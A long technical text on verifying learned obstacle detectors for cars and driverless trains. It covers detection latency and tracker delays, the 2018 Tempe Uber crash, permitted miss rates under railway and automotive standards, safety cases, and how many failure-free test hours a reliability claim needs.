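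Some jitter comes from the scene. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then examines each one, so a busy street takes longer to process than an empty road. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the number of objects Faster R-CNN detected and the time this last stage took. For YOLOv3, which considers a fixed number of boxes, the correlation was 0.43. Hostile inputs can also lengthen processing.

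A detector can run faster when image quality gets worse. When Liu and colleagues added artificial rain of 200 mm an hour to the images, Faster R-CNN's average processing time fell from 321 to 309 ms because it found fewer candidate objects to examine.

An ordinary benchmark compares the detector's boxes with the labels for the same frame, however long the boxes took to compute. Streaming perception instead compares the latest available output at each instant with the objects' positions at that instant.

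Suppose a fixed camera films a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h and fills a box 0.6 m wide. The detector takes 173 ms, YOLOv3's average in Liu and colleagues' test, and outputs a box that fits the pedestrian perfectly in the frame it received. By then, the pedestrian has moved 0.24 m. The old box and the true one share 0.36 m of width and together cover 0.84 m, which gives an overlap of 0.43. Benchmarks commonly require 0.5, so the box counts as a miss. It remains the latest output until the next one arrives, when the scene it shows is 346 ms old. A faster detector with slightly worse boxes could score higher than this one on a streaming benchmark.

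If each frame carries an accurate capture time, the tracker can compensate for part of the delay by projecting the object's position forward to the present. Correcting only for the average latency is not enough, because YOLOv3's shortest and longest times differ by 57 ms, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 1.1 m. Wrong times also distort the estimated speed. If two frames are 50 ms apart but the tracker assumes 100 ms, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s appears to approach it at only 10 m/s. Projection cannot help with an obstacle that the detector has not yet found.

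Some delays are rare but long. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, propose a timer for learned driving controllers, which can behave badly when an observation arrives later than it did in training. If no observation arrives within a set limit, a simpler rule-based controller takes over. The same idea could work for an obstacle detector, although it would not catch outputs that arrive on time but omit the obstacle.

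### How a tracker turns a brief miss into a long delay

Suppose a tracker runs at 10 frames a second and, to filter out false alarms, confirms an object only after three detections in a row. If the detector finds the obstacle in frames 1, 2 and 3, the tracker confirms it at frame 3.

The delay from one missed frame depends on which frame the detector misses. If it misses frame 1, the tracker confirms the object at frame 4, which is 0.1 seconds late. If it misses frame 2, the count restarts at frame 3 and the tracker confirms the object at frame 5, 0.2 seconds late. If it misses frame 3, the two earlier detections no longer count, and the tracker confirms the object at frame 6, 0.3 seconds late. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 6 m in that time.

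With repeated misses the delay grows quickly. If the detector finds the object in each frame with probability q, and misses are independent, the average number of frames until three detections in a row is

1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³

The tracker needs on average 3.7 frames when q = 0.9 and 14 frames when q = 0.5. The second figure is 11 frames more than the minimum of three, and the car travels another 22 m in that time. Real misses often come in clusters, which changes these averages. With a more lenient rule, such as three detections within the last five frames, any single miss adds at most 0.1 seconds of delay, but more false alarms get through.

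Taherin and colleagues describe a tracker that deletes a confirmed object as soon as one frame lacks a matching detection. When the detector finds the object again, the tracker has to confirm it from the beginning, so one missed frame removes the object from the output for several frames.

In driving video, at least one confirmed object had no matching detection in 61% of the frames on which YOLO26x ran. That figure overstates flicker, because the video had only five frames a second and some of these objects had probably left the picture or passed behind something. A frame also counts even if only one of its many objects has no match.

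Taherin and colleagues keep such an object at its predicted position for up to two frames if the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. This raised average precision from 0.577 to 0.617. Keeping objects for five or eight frames made accuracy worse, because boxes stayed in places the objects had left. The method helps only with objects that the tracker has already confirmed, so it does nothing for a pedestrian whose third detection failed. Taherin and colleagues offer no guarantees for safety-critical use.

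### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A tracker can also lose time when the detector finds the obstacle in every frame but keeps changing its class. This happened on the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

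The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automated driving system and one operator on board. It was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 m/s, as in the example above. Radar picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system tracked her until the end. It never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the SUV's path |
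| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly ahead |

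The system predicted an object's path from a typical goal for its class and from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An unknown object got no goal, and the system assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history. After such a change, it had no speed for a woman who had been walking steadily across the road, and it treated her as stationary.

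The lost history explains only part of the wrong predictions. The classification stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, which gave the system a second of history, but it still predicted that the bicycle would continue along the left lane. The NTSB notes that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, it had designed the software to suppress braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator at the start of that second. By the end of it, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual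 slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at about 39 mph.

The wrong path prediction contributed more to the collision than the one-second suppression of braking did. The system limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 m from the impact point when the suppression began. Braking immediately within those limits would have slowed it only to about 35 mph by that point. But 2.5 seconds before the impact, it was still about 48 m away, and braking within the same limits would have stopped it in about 42 m.

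According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's later software kept an object's history when its class changed, no longer suppressed braking, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. Uber replayed the crash data through this software and reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The replay covers one encounter, which the developers already knew about, and the software also contained other changes.

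The NTSB's case page, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, lists the distracted operator, not detection timing, as the probable cause and Uber's safety failings as contributing factors. The crash still shows why verifiers need to be careful about what they count as a detection, because a test that checked only whether the system had reported an object would have recorded a success 5.6 seconds before the impact.

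### Different results from the same input

Paul and colleagues point out that a network gives the same result when it processes the same frame twice. Even so, replaying a recorded drive on a vehicle's computer may not always reproduce the same detections.

Rounding is one reason a detector's output can vary between runs. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may add the parts in a different order each time. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order can affect the total. In the common 32-bit format, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore changes nothing, and subtracting 100 million then leaves 0. Subtracting 100 million first and then adding 1 gives 1. In a detector the differences are normally tiny and matter only when a score is almost exactly at the threshold. Engineers can often force a fixed order, but this slows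 the detector down.

Message scheduling probably matters more, because it can determine which frames the detector receives. Liu and colleagues studied the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of programs that passes sensor data between a vehicle's software components. Delivery times varied more as more components subscribed to the same camera. When eight components received large images through the newer version, ROS 2, four got them quickly and four much later. The sender's queue held only one image, so a new image could replace one that the software had not yet sent.

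Competition for the processor has a similar effect. When YOLOv3 ran alone, the standard deviation of its processing time was 2% of the mean under three of the scheduling policies that Liu and colleagues tried. When a second network ran alongside it, the standard deviation rose to 14 or 15% of the mean. Because of this variation, a detector that can process only nine frames in ten may skip different frames in two runs of the same recording. If it skips the third frame of an encounter in one run, the tracker may confirm the obstacle 0.3 seconds later than in the other.

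Liu and colleagues measured only times, so their work does not show how often timing changes the detections. Taherin and colleagues ran their software on recorded clips frame by frame, and its decisions about when to run the detector matched on two different computers to within rounding. A replay that waits for the detector to finish each frame can therefore be highly repeatable, but it hides the dropped and late frames that occur when a camera keeps producing frames while the detector is still running.

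Faulty memory can also make one run differ from the next. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) flipped single bits in detectors' memory. In the worst cases, one flipped bit removed about 90% of the correct detections from an image or added more than 100 false ones. A temporary fault of this kind disappears before anyone can repeat the run. These figures don't measure how often harmful flips will occur in a vehicle.

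### Testing across the possible timings

These effects can combine to decide whether a car stops in time. Suppose a pedestrian becomes detectable 40 m ahead of the car in the example. Depending on the phase, the first frame comes at between 40 and 38 m. The tracker needs three detections in a row, processing takes 150 ms, and the car brakes at a constant 7 m/s², which stops it in 28.6 m. The detector misses at most one frame:

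| Missed frame | Distance left at confirmation | Does the car stop in time? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 to 33 m | Yes |
| First | 29 to 31 m | Yes |
| Second | 27 to 29 m | In about a fifth of phases |
| Third | 25 to 27 m | No |

A single run of this encounter may pass or fail by luck, so it is better to repeat the test and deliberately vary the timing.

The tester first varies the phase. On a test track, this means releasing the dummy at different points in the camera's cycle, for example at ten offsets 10 ms apart. With recorded data, the tester can film at 100 frames a second and keep every tenth frame, starting from a different frame each time. This gives ten versions of the same approach at 10 frames a second, each displaced by 0.2 m from the one before. However, a camera running at 100 frames a second needs shorter exposures, so its images have less motion blur and more noise than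 those from the vehicle's own camera would. The ten versions also come from a single encounter, which matters when they are used to estimate a miss rate.

Next, the tester repeats each phase several times without changing anything. If the results at one phase differ, the cause is scheduling, arithmetic or an uncontrolled condition such as the light, not the phase. These runs should use the vehicle's own computer with all its usual programs running, and replayed frames should arrive at the camera's real rate whether or not the detector is ready.

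To locate a delay, the tester needs timestamps from a common clock for at least five events: the frame's exposure, its arrival at the detector, the detector's output, the track's confirmation and the brake command. Each output should carry the number of the frame it describes, because otherwise a late report about an old frame looks like a prompt report about a new one. The log should also record every change in an object's class and every predicted path, because at Tempe the delay arose after the first detection.

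Repeating a test will rarely be enough to reveal long delays. At 10 frames a second, a delay that affects one frame in 10,000 occurs about every 17 minutes, so thirty test runs of five seconds each have only a 14% chance of including it. The tester should therefore inject delays by holding back a frame by 50, 100 or 200 ms, dropping one or two frames just before the track would be confirmed, or loading the processor with another network. If the design includes a timer like Su and colleagues', these tests also show whether it switches to the backup in time.

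The test should produce a distribution of detection times. For each run, the tester records how much time or distance remained when the tracker confirmed the obstacle, and compares it with the minimum the vehicle needs to stop. For each injected delay, the summary gives the median, the slowest detections and the share that came too late. Hsu's vehicle 11, which gave very late warnings on low beam, would fail such a test.

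After the Tempe crash, according to the NTSB, Volvo simulated how the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off while Uber's system drove, would have responded. Volvo ran 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. A single simulation would most likely have shown only that the car avoids her. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, with no flicker, late frames or changes of class, so the real spread of outcomes could have been wider.

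## Setting the permitted rate of missed obstacles

Volvo's simulated car avoided the Tempe pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations. Whether that is good enough depends on how often a car meets such a pedestrian and how many collisions people will accept, neither of which the simulation measures. The verifier needs a limit on missed obstacles before testing starts, because a limit chosen afterwards can always be set to fit the detector's results.

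### From accidents to misses

Four factors connect the accident rate to the detector:

accidents per hour = demands per hour × miss rate per demand × chance that a miss leads to a collision × chance that a collision causes the harm in question

In an invented example, a city car may kill at most one pedestrian in 100 million hours of driving. It meets one pedestrian an hour whom it has to detect. One miss in ten ends in a collision, because most people get out of the way, and one collision in ten is fatal. The permitted miss rate is then 10⁻⁸ ÷ (1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁶, or one pedestrian in a million. On a faster road, where half the collisions would be fatal, it is one in five million. A real project would need evidence for each of these inputs.

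Safety standards usually replace some of these factors with classes. Under ISO 26262, engineers grade a hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it matters (exposure), and by whether the people involved can still prevent the harm (controllability). These grades combine into an integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorous the development must be. Guidance for large aeroplanes sets a rate directly from severity, and allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Railway engineers use four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of tolerable hazard rates. SIL 3 covers 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 covers 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸.

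### The freight train's limit

Gleirscher and colleagues chose a permitted rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the lenient end of SIL 3, for their driverless freight train. They reasoned that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. The ATO-RISK research project also recommended SIL 3 as the strictest level needed and described conditions under which a less strict level might be enough.

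With two demands in 24 hours, the limit is 10⁻⁷ ÷ (2 ÷ 24) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per demand. Gleirscher and colleagues count every miss as dangerous, so the limit makes no allowance for misses that happen to cause no harm. The miss rates they consider for a single channel start at 0.02, about 17,000 times the limit, because published reports suggested that neither neural networks nor conventional image processing could yet do better.

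The limit applies to each train. Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years, but a fleet of 1,000 trains running continuously could miss an obstacle about every 14 months and still comply.

The severity argument is open to challenge. *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković et al., 2022) reports that collisions account for only about 1% of casualties in European railway accidents. Trains kill 250 to 300 people a year at level crossings and more than 600 others on the tracks, not counting suicides. A freight train is as dangerous to these people as a passenger train, however few people are on board. The paper proposes holding the detector to at least the same safety level as other on-board control equipment, with SIL 4 as the goal. That would make the limit at least ten times stricter.

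The demand rate matters even more. Rosić and colleagues surveyed 68 Serbian train drivers with an average of 21.7 years of experience, who reported 174 collisions and 569 near misses with trains, objects, people, large animals and vehicles at level crossings. If each drove 1,500 hours a year, that is one dangerous encounter in about 3,000 hours, while Gleirscher and colleagues assume one demand every 12 hours. The two figures count different things. The assumed demands include fog and covered lenses, and the drivers often gave only rough frequencies and had probably forgotten many harmless encounters. Still, the permitted miss rate varies enormously with the definition:

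| Demands | Permitted misses per demand at 10⁻⁷ per hour | At 10⁻⁸ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 1.2 in 10 million | 1.2 in 100 million |
| 2 a day | 1.2 in a million | 1.2 in 10 million |
| 1 in 3,000 hours | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 |

Even the most lenient figure in the table is far below 0.02.

To justify relaxing the limit, an operator could try to show that most misses would not end in a collision. In the survey, drivers reported 255 near misses with people and 53 collisions, so about one in six of these dangerous encounters ended in a collision. The proportion is probably higher when a detection system misses someone on the track, because the train gives no warning, whereas drivers sound the horn when they see a person.

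EU railway law offers another way to set the target. According to Rosić and colleagues, a new system has to preserve the existing level of safety, so an obstacle detector must do at least as well as a train driver. This avoids the argument over 10⁻⁷ but requires knowing how often drivers miss obstacles, which accident statistics do not show. The statistics include collisions in which the driver saw a car on a crossing and braked at once, and they omit cases in which the driver overlooked a person who then stepped clear. Denmark's records, which Rosić and colleagues found the most detailed, have the same problem, although they list 199 accidents involving obstacles in 2019 and more than 1,200 other risky events.

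### What the requirement has to name

A limit of 1.2 misses per million demands means little unless the requirement defines a demand. Train drivers ignore thin branches and empty packaging, slow down for thick branches, and stop for a rockfall, braking hard if they have to. When the obstacle is a person, drivers sound the horn first, then brake if the person cannot get clear. A cardboard box could call for any of several responses, depending on its size, position and contents.

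Drivers also judge what will happen next. Rosić and colleagues found that drivers only sound the horn for a railway worker on the track, because workers are trained to step aside in time, but start braking from far away for a small child. A car speeding towards a level crossing worries them more than a nearer one that is just leaving it. If the requirement is only to detect "obstacles", the developers make these judgements when they label the training images.

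The requirement must also specify a distance and a time. At 120 km/h the train covers 33 m per second. If it needs 900 m to stop and a person becomes visible at 1,000 m, the system has three seconds to report the person and start braking. A two-second gap in detections can be harmless, but after a four-second gap the person counts as missed, even if the detector finds them in every later frame.

Without a limit on false alarms, a detector that always reported an obstacle would pass. Railways traditionally assume the worst when in doubt, but Rosić and colleagues point out that emergency braking can derail a train, and that a train without staff takes much longer to get moving again. If the operator accepts one needless stop per month of continuous running, a detector processing ten frames a second can cause no more than one in about 26 million frames.

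A complete requirement, with illustrative figures, might read as follows. On the approved lines, when visibility is at least 1,500 m, the detector must report people, road vehicles and rigid objects taller than 30 cm on the train's track before the train comes within 900 m of them. It may miss at most 1.2 in a million of these, must never lose a reported object for more than one second, and may cause at most one needless emergency stop in 720 hours. A tester can check each part, though some are harder to check than others.

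### What assessors ask for in late 2026

None of the main standards or regulations for learned components sets a permitted rate of missed obstacles. They mostly tell the developer to choose and justify a target.

| Document | Legal force | Does it set a number? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022), road vehicles | Voluntary standard | No, the developer sets acceptance criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | No |
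| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), autonomous products | Voluntary standard | No |
| EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716, railways | Standards used in railway approval | Rates for each SIL, but no SIL for obstacle detectors |
| EASA concept paper on machine learning (second issue, 2024) | Guidance | No, limits come from existing aviation rules |
| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, aviation | Still a draft in 2025 | No, limits come from the aircraft's safety assessment |
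| UN Regulation No. 185, automated driving | Binding where applied, but not yet in force | No |
| UN global technical regulation on automated driving | Template for national rules | No |

ISO, UL and the European bodies revise these documents, so an applicant should agree on the edition with the assessor at the start.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera and network may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The low sun is a triggering condition. Engineers have to make the vehicle safe under the triggering conditions they know about and find as many of the unknown ones as they can. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a life cycle for AI components: choosing the approach, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying the result. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify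 which safety requirements the AI must fulfil.

Railway applicants have to combine standards. Gleirscher and colleagues explain that EN 50129 accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults. Imperfect training is not a random hardware fault, so they turn to UL 4600, which covers autonomous products of all kinds and lets the applicant include failures caused by such training. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the newer software standard, EN 50716, discusses AI only in general terms in an annex. In 2022, Rosić and colleagues found no requirements for on-board obstacle detectors in either the EU's technical specifications or national rules.

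EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for applicants who use machine learning. SAE and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have been jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, a development process that authorities could accept. The guidance and the standard both leave the permitted failure rate to the aircraft's safety assessment.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two matching sets of rules for self-driving cars, the most important change for cars that year. One set, draft Regulation No. 185, is for countries in a 1958 agreement that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including the EU states, Japan and South Korea. The United Nations (2026) notified these countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it has no legal force yet in early December 2026. A UN official expected it to enter into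 force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The second set is for a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. The set does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each member should begin a national process for adopting some or all of it, and should explain in writing if it cannot.

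According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both sets of rules require an automated car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must submit a safety case, monitor its cars in service and report significant safety events. UN News (2026) reports that the manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, and that its test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria.

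The drafters chose this approach deliberately. Japan's representative told a March session that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under one proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the driver comparison, with no single approach presumed better. Two manufacturers could then derive different miss rates from the same regulation and both comply.

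### How a safety case connects the target to the evidence

A safety case breaks the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, start from a contract for the detector. The contract lists assumptions A about the operating conditions and guarantees G about the output. For the train, A would include the approved lines and the visibility, and G would include reporting a person before the train is 900 m away. No real detector fulfils the contract for every input, so the claim becomes a probability:

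P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ the acceptance criterion

For the train, the required probability of detecting an obstacle is 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per demand. This probability has to weight each input by how often it occurs in service, but a test set usually counts every sample equally. For example, a detector might miss 1% of obstacles by day and 5% at night. If 10% of the test samples were taken at night, the measured miss rate is 1.4%. If the train runs at night 40% of the time, the miss rate in service is 2.6%. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the assurance gap.

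AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, guides engineers in building this argument for a learned component. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the argument. For the train, the first stage would assign the detector its share of the tolerable hazard rate, and the second would turn that share into requirements on objects, distances and gaps. The third and fourth stages cover the data and the training. In the fifth, engineers verify the trained network, and in the sixth they check that it still meets its requirements once it is part of the train.

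The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence from every defined operating scenario and for test data that developers have not used in training. AMLAS, York's method for assuring machine learning, does not specify how many tests are enough, and it produces long safety arguments. Zeller and Schnitzer cite a case study that applied it to a pedestrian detector with very restricted operating conditions, and they judge the resulting safety case to be huge and not clearly complete.

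Burton and Herd examine where such arguments tend to be weak. The stated context may be wrong, the evidence may be poor, or good evidence may fail to support the claim above it. They rank the remaining uncertainty on a four-level scale by the economist Sheila Dow. For the train, the lowest level is chance in whether the detector misses the next obstacle. The second is statistical uncertainty from a limited number of tests. The third is that the evidence may be incomplete, for example because nobody tested in snow. The fourth is that the engineers may misunderstand the situation itself, as when they never considered that a tarpaulin could blow onto the line. A confidence interval addresses only the first two levels, however many tests the engineers run.

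Nobody can write a complete definition of a pedestrian. One proposal is to require the detector to report every obstacle, human or not, and to restrict the conditions in which the vehicle operates. This makes the safety claim easier to defend, but later software must then decide which obstacles require an emergency stop.

### What Siemens could not demonstrate

In the safe.trAIn project, Siemens and its partners built an example safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the team listed 22 "AI safety concerns", properties of AI that may make a system less safe, and tried to show that each was under control. The team divided each concern into concrete goals for the train and gave each goal a verifiable requirement, usually with a threshold. It then assigned the necessary measurements and reviews to phases of development and operation.

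The team could address many of the concerns. It could check for inaccurate labels, overfitting and lack of robustness with existing methods, often automatically. It relied on reviews for poor documentation or an untrustworthy data source.

The project could not show that results from synthetic images carry over to real ones. It lacked methods for identifying the rare, difficult situations in the train's operating conditions and for reliably detecting unfamiliar scenes in service. It did not address the uncertainty in the detector's output, and it had not applied the available methods for detecting when conditions had drifted from the training data. These gaps are serious when the limit is about one miss in a million, because rare situations could easily account for most of the remaining misses.

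The team also dismissed the concern that the objects themselves might change, because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is true of people, but new kinds of vehicles will appear at level crossings over the decades a train can run.

The thresholds are another weak point. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that it may not be clear how a concern affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to judge what value is good enough. If experts decide that 2% wrong labels are acceptable, nobody can calculate how this affects the 1.2 misses per million. The safety case can then meet every threshold without showing that the train meets its hazard rate.

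### Numbers or process?

People who favour numerical targets want safety claims that can be shown to be false. For example, dividing 10⁻⁷ by the demand rate showed that one camera channel falls short by a factor of at least 17,000, which a review of the developer's procedures might never have revealed. In comments to the US road safety agency, Consumer Reports (2026) argued that comparing a system with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria for judging the comparison. The organisation supports safety cases but warns that, without independent evaluation, they could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It also wants companies to report the miles driven, because nobody can tell from the number of crashes alone whether a system is safe.

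One argument for process-based assurance is that the miss rate in service cannot be measured reliably. It depends on how often each kind of obstacle, weather and light occurs, and no one knows this distribution well for city traffic. Showing a very low rate also takes an enormous number of test hours. Software engineers faced a similar problem long before neural networks, and ISO 26262 requires them to use rigorous methods instead of proving a failure rate. A process can also cover matters that a single test campaign cannot, such as who may change the training data and what happens after an incident.

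But the older methods gained acceptance through use on code that people could read, and no comparable experience supports using them for detectors. Burton and Herd note that the industry has not agreed on which methods are sufficient for a learned function, and that when an argument mixes measurements with qualitative reasoning, it is often unclear what level of remaining risk it has established. A manufacturer could follow every recommended step and still not know whether its detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand or one in a million.

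A numerical limit can also look more precise than it is. The train's limit changes by a factor of about 250 depending on whether the demand rate is assumed or derived from the drivers' survey. Burton and Herd conclude that a safety case needs both kinds of evidence, because a measured failure rate holds only under assumptions that have to be defended in words. This seems right, and it suggests how to divide the work for the freight train. The regulator would set the tolerable hazard rate, the operator would count demands on its own line, and an independent assessor would judge whether the test conditions resemble that line. If the operator counted ten demands a day instead of two, the permitted miss rate would fall to a fifth of its previous value, and the operator would need new evidence even if its development process had been faultless.

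## How many test hours a claim needs

The freight train's detection system may miss at most one obstacle in ten million hours. Suppose the operator runs it on the line, has people check its reports against what was on the track, and finds no misses. The required test time then depends only on the limit on misses and the confidence level.

### The zero-failure rule

If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). A system that averages one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without one, so a failure-free test of that length is weak evidence that a system fails less often than that. The same system has only a 5% chance of running for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

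The tester chooses T so that a system exactly at the limit would survive with probability 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. A worse system would be even less likely to survive. Solving e^(−λT) = 1 − C for T gives

T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

This is about 3/λ at 95% confidence and 4.6/λ at 99%. The years in the table assume that the vehicles run day and night.

| Limit per hour | Hours at 95% | Years, 1 vehicle | Years, 100 vehicles | Hours at 99% | Years, 1 vehicle | Years, 100 vehicles |
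|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 0.34 | 460,000 | 53 | 0.53 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 | 3.4 | 4.6 million | 530 | 5.3 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 | 34 | 46 million | 5,300 | 53 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 | 340 | 460 million | 53,000 | 530 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 | 3,400 | 4.6 billion | 530,000 | 5,300 |

To show with 95% confidence that the freight train meets its limit of 10⁻⁷, a fleet of 100 trains would have to run for 34 years without missing an obstacle. Raising the confidence to 99% increases that time by about half, whereas making the limit ten times stricter increases it tenfold.

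The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. If many manufacturers tested systems whose failure rate was exactly at the limit, about one in 20 would see no failures and wrongly claim to be below it. The 95% is not the probability that a particular train meets its limit. Calculating that probability requires an assumption, made before the test, about how reliable the train is likely to be.

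### Allowing for failures

A single miss does not have to end the campaign. If the tester decides to accept up to k failures, T has to be long enough that a system at the limit would have only a 5% chance of k or fewer. With m = λT, the condition is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05

| Failures accepted | Replaces 3 in 3/λ | Hours for 10⁻⁷ | Years, 100 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 30 million | 34 |
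| 1 | 4.7 | 47 million | 54 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 63 million | 72 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 78 million | 88 |

Longer campaigns help the manufacturer because a good system can fail a short test by bad luck. A train with a miss rate one tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 30 million hours, which would fail a test that allows none. If the test instead runs for 78 million hours and allows up to three misses, the same train has less than a 1% chance of failing.

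The tester has to decide before the test how many failures to accept. Suppose a manufacturer plans to accept none, but extends the test to 47 million hours after one failure and to 63 million after a second. A train whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would have a 9.4% chance of passing, either at the planned end or after one of the extensions. That is nearly double the 5% that the manufacturer would report.

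### A demonstration on a Dutch railway

Between June and September 2025, a passenger train drove itself between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands, without passengers but with a safety driver on board. The runs tested automatic stabling (moving trains between stations and the yards where they park). *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 automatic runs, covering 392 km in 9 hours 45 minutes of driving, and no missed obstacles.

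If no failures occurred in that time, it supports a rate below 3 ÷ 9.75, or about 0.31 per hour. The record is therefore compatible with a train that misses an obstacle every 3.25 hours, a rate about three million times the freight train's limit. Even 24 hours without a miss would have supported only a rate below 0.125 per hour.

The whole period probably should not count as failure-free. Early in the campaign, safety drivers intervened as the train approached obstacles, because of problems in the collision-avoidance system and its integration with the rest of the train. Counting one of these interventions as a dangerous failure raises the bound to 0.49 per hour, and counting three raises it to 0.79. Excluding the early runs because the team later updated the software would also weaken the bound, since fewer test hours would remain.

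The team also drove towards a mannequin on a shunting track at least ten times, at 20 km/h, in daylight and dry weather. Ten detections in ten runs support a claim that the miss rate is below 26% per demand, since a detector that misses 26% of mannequins has a 5% chance of detecting ten in a row.

Many of the hours on the main line did not test whether the system could detect a person in time to stop. In tests with the train standing still, the stereo camera consistently found people up to 50 m away. Braakman and colleagues estimate that the train needs 50 m to stop from 34 km/h and 247 m from 80 km/h. At 80 km/h, it would have hit a person on the track even if the detector had worked as well as it did in those tests. The team presents the trial as showing that the functions work together in favourable conditions, which the trial supports, and does not claim a failure rate.

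### The case against testing alone

Software engineers did this arithmetic long before they had to test trained detectors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They calculated that testers would need to see three failures to distinguish this system from one ten times as likely to fail, with a small risk of mistaking either for the other. That would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

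Extrapolating from how fast software improves as engineers fix bugs can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. A line through the logarithms of these values reached the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. The calculation optimistically assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

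They did find an exception when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to even their extreme target would take only 16 days. They set such systems aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second.

An obstacle detector also processes about ten frames a second, but the safety claim depends on demands, and the freight train meets only two a day. The zero-failure rule works for demands too. To support a limit of 1.2 misses per million, the detector must handle 2.5 million demands without a miss, which would take 3,400 years in service. Staged at one a minute, they would take less than five years on a single test track. Staging helps only if the encounters are as varied as real ones, and achieving that variety is also the main difficulty with shortening a campaign by simulation.

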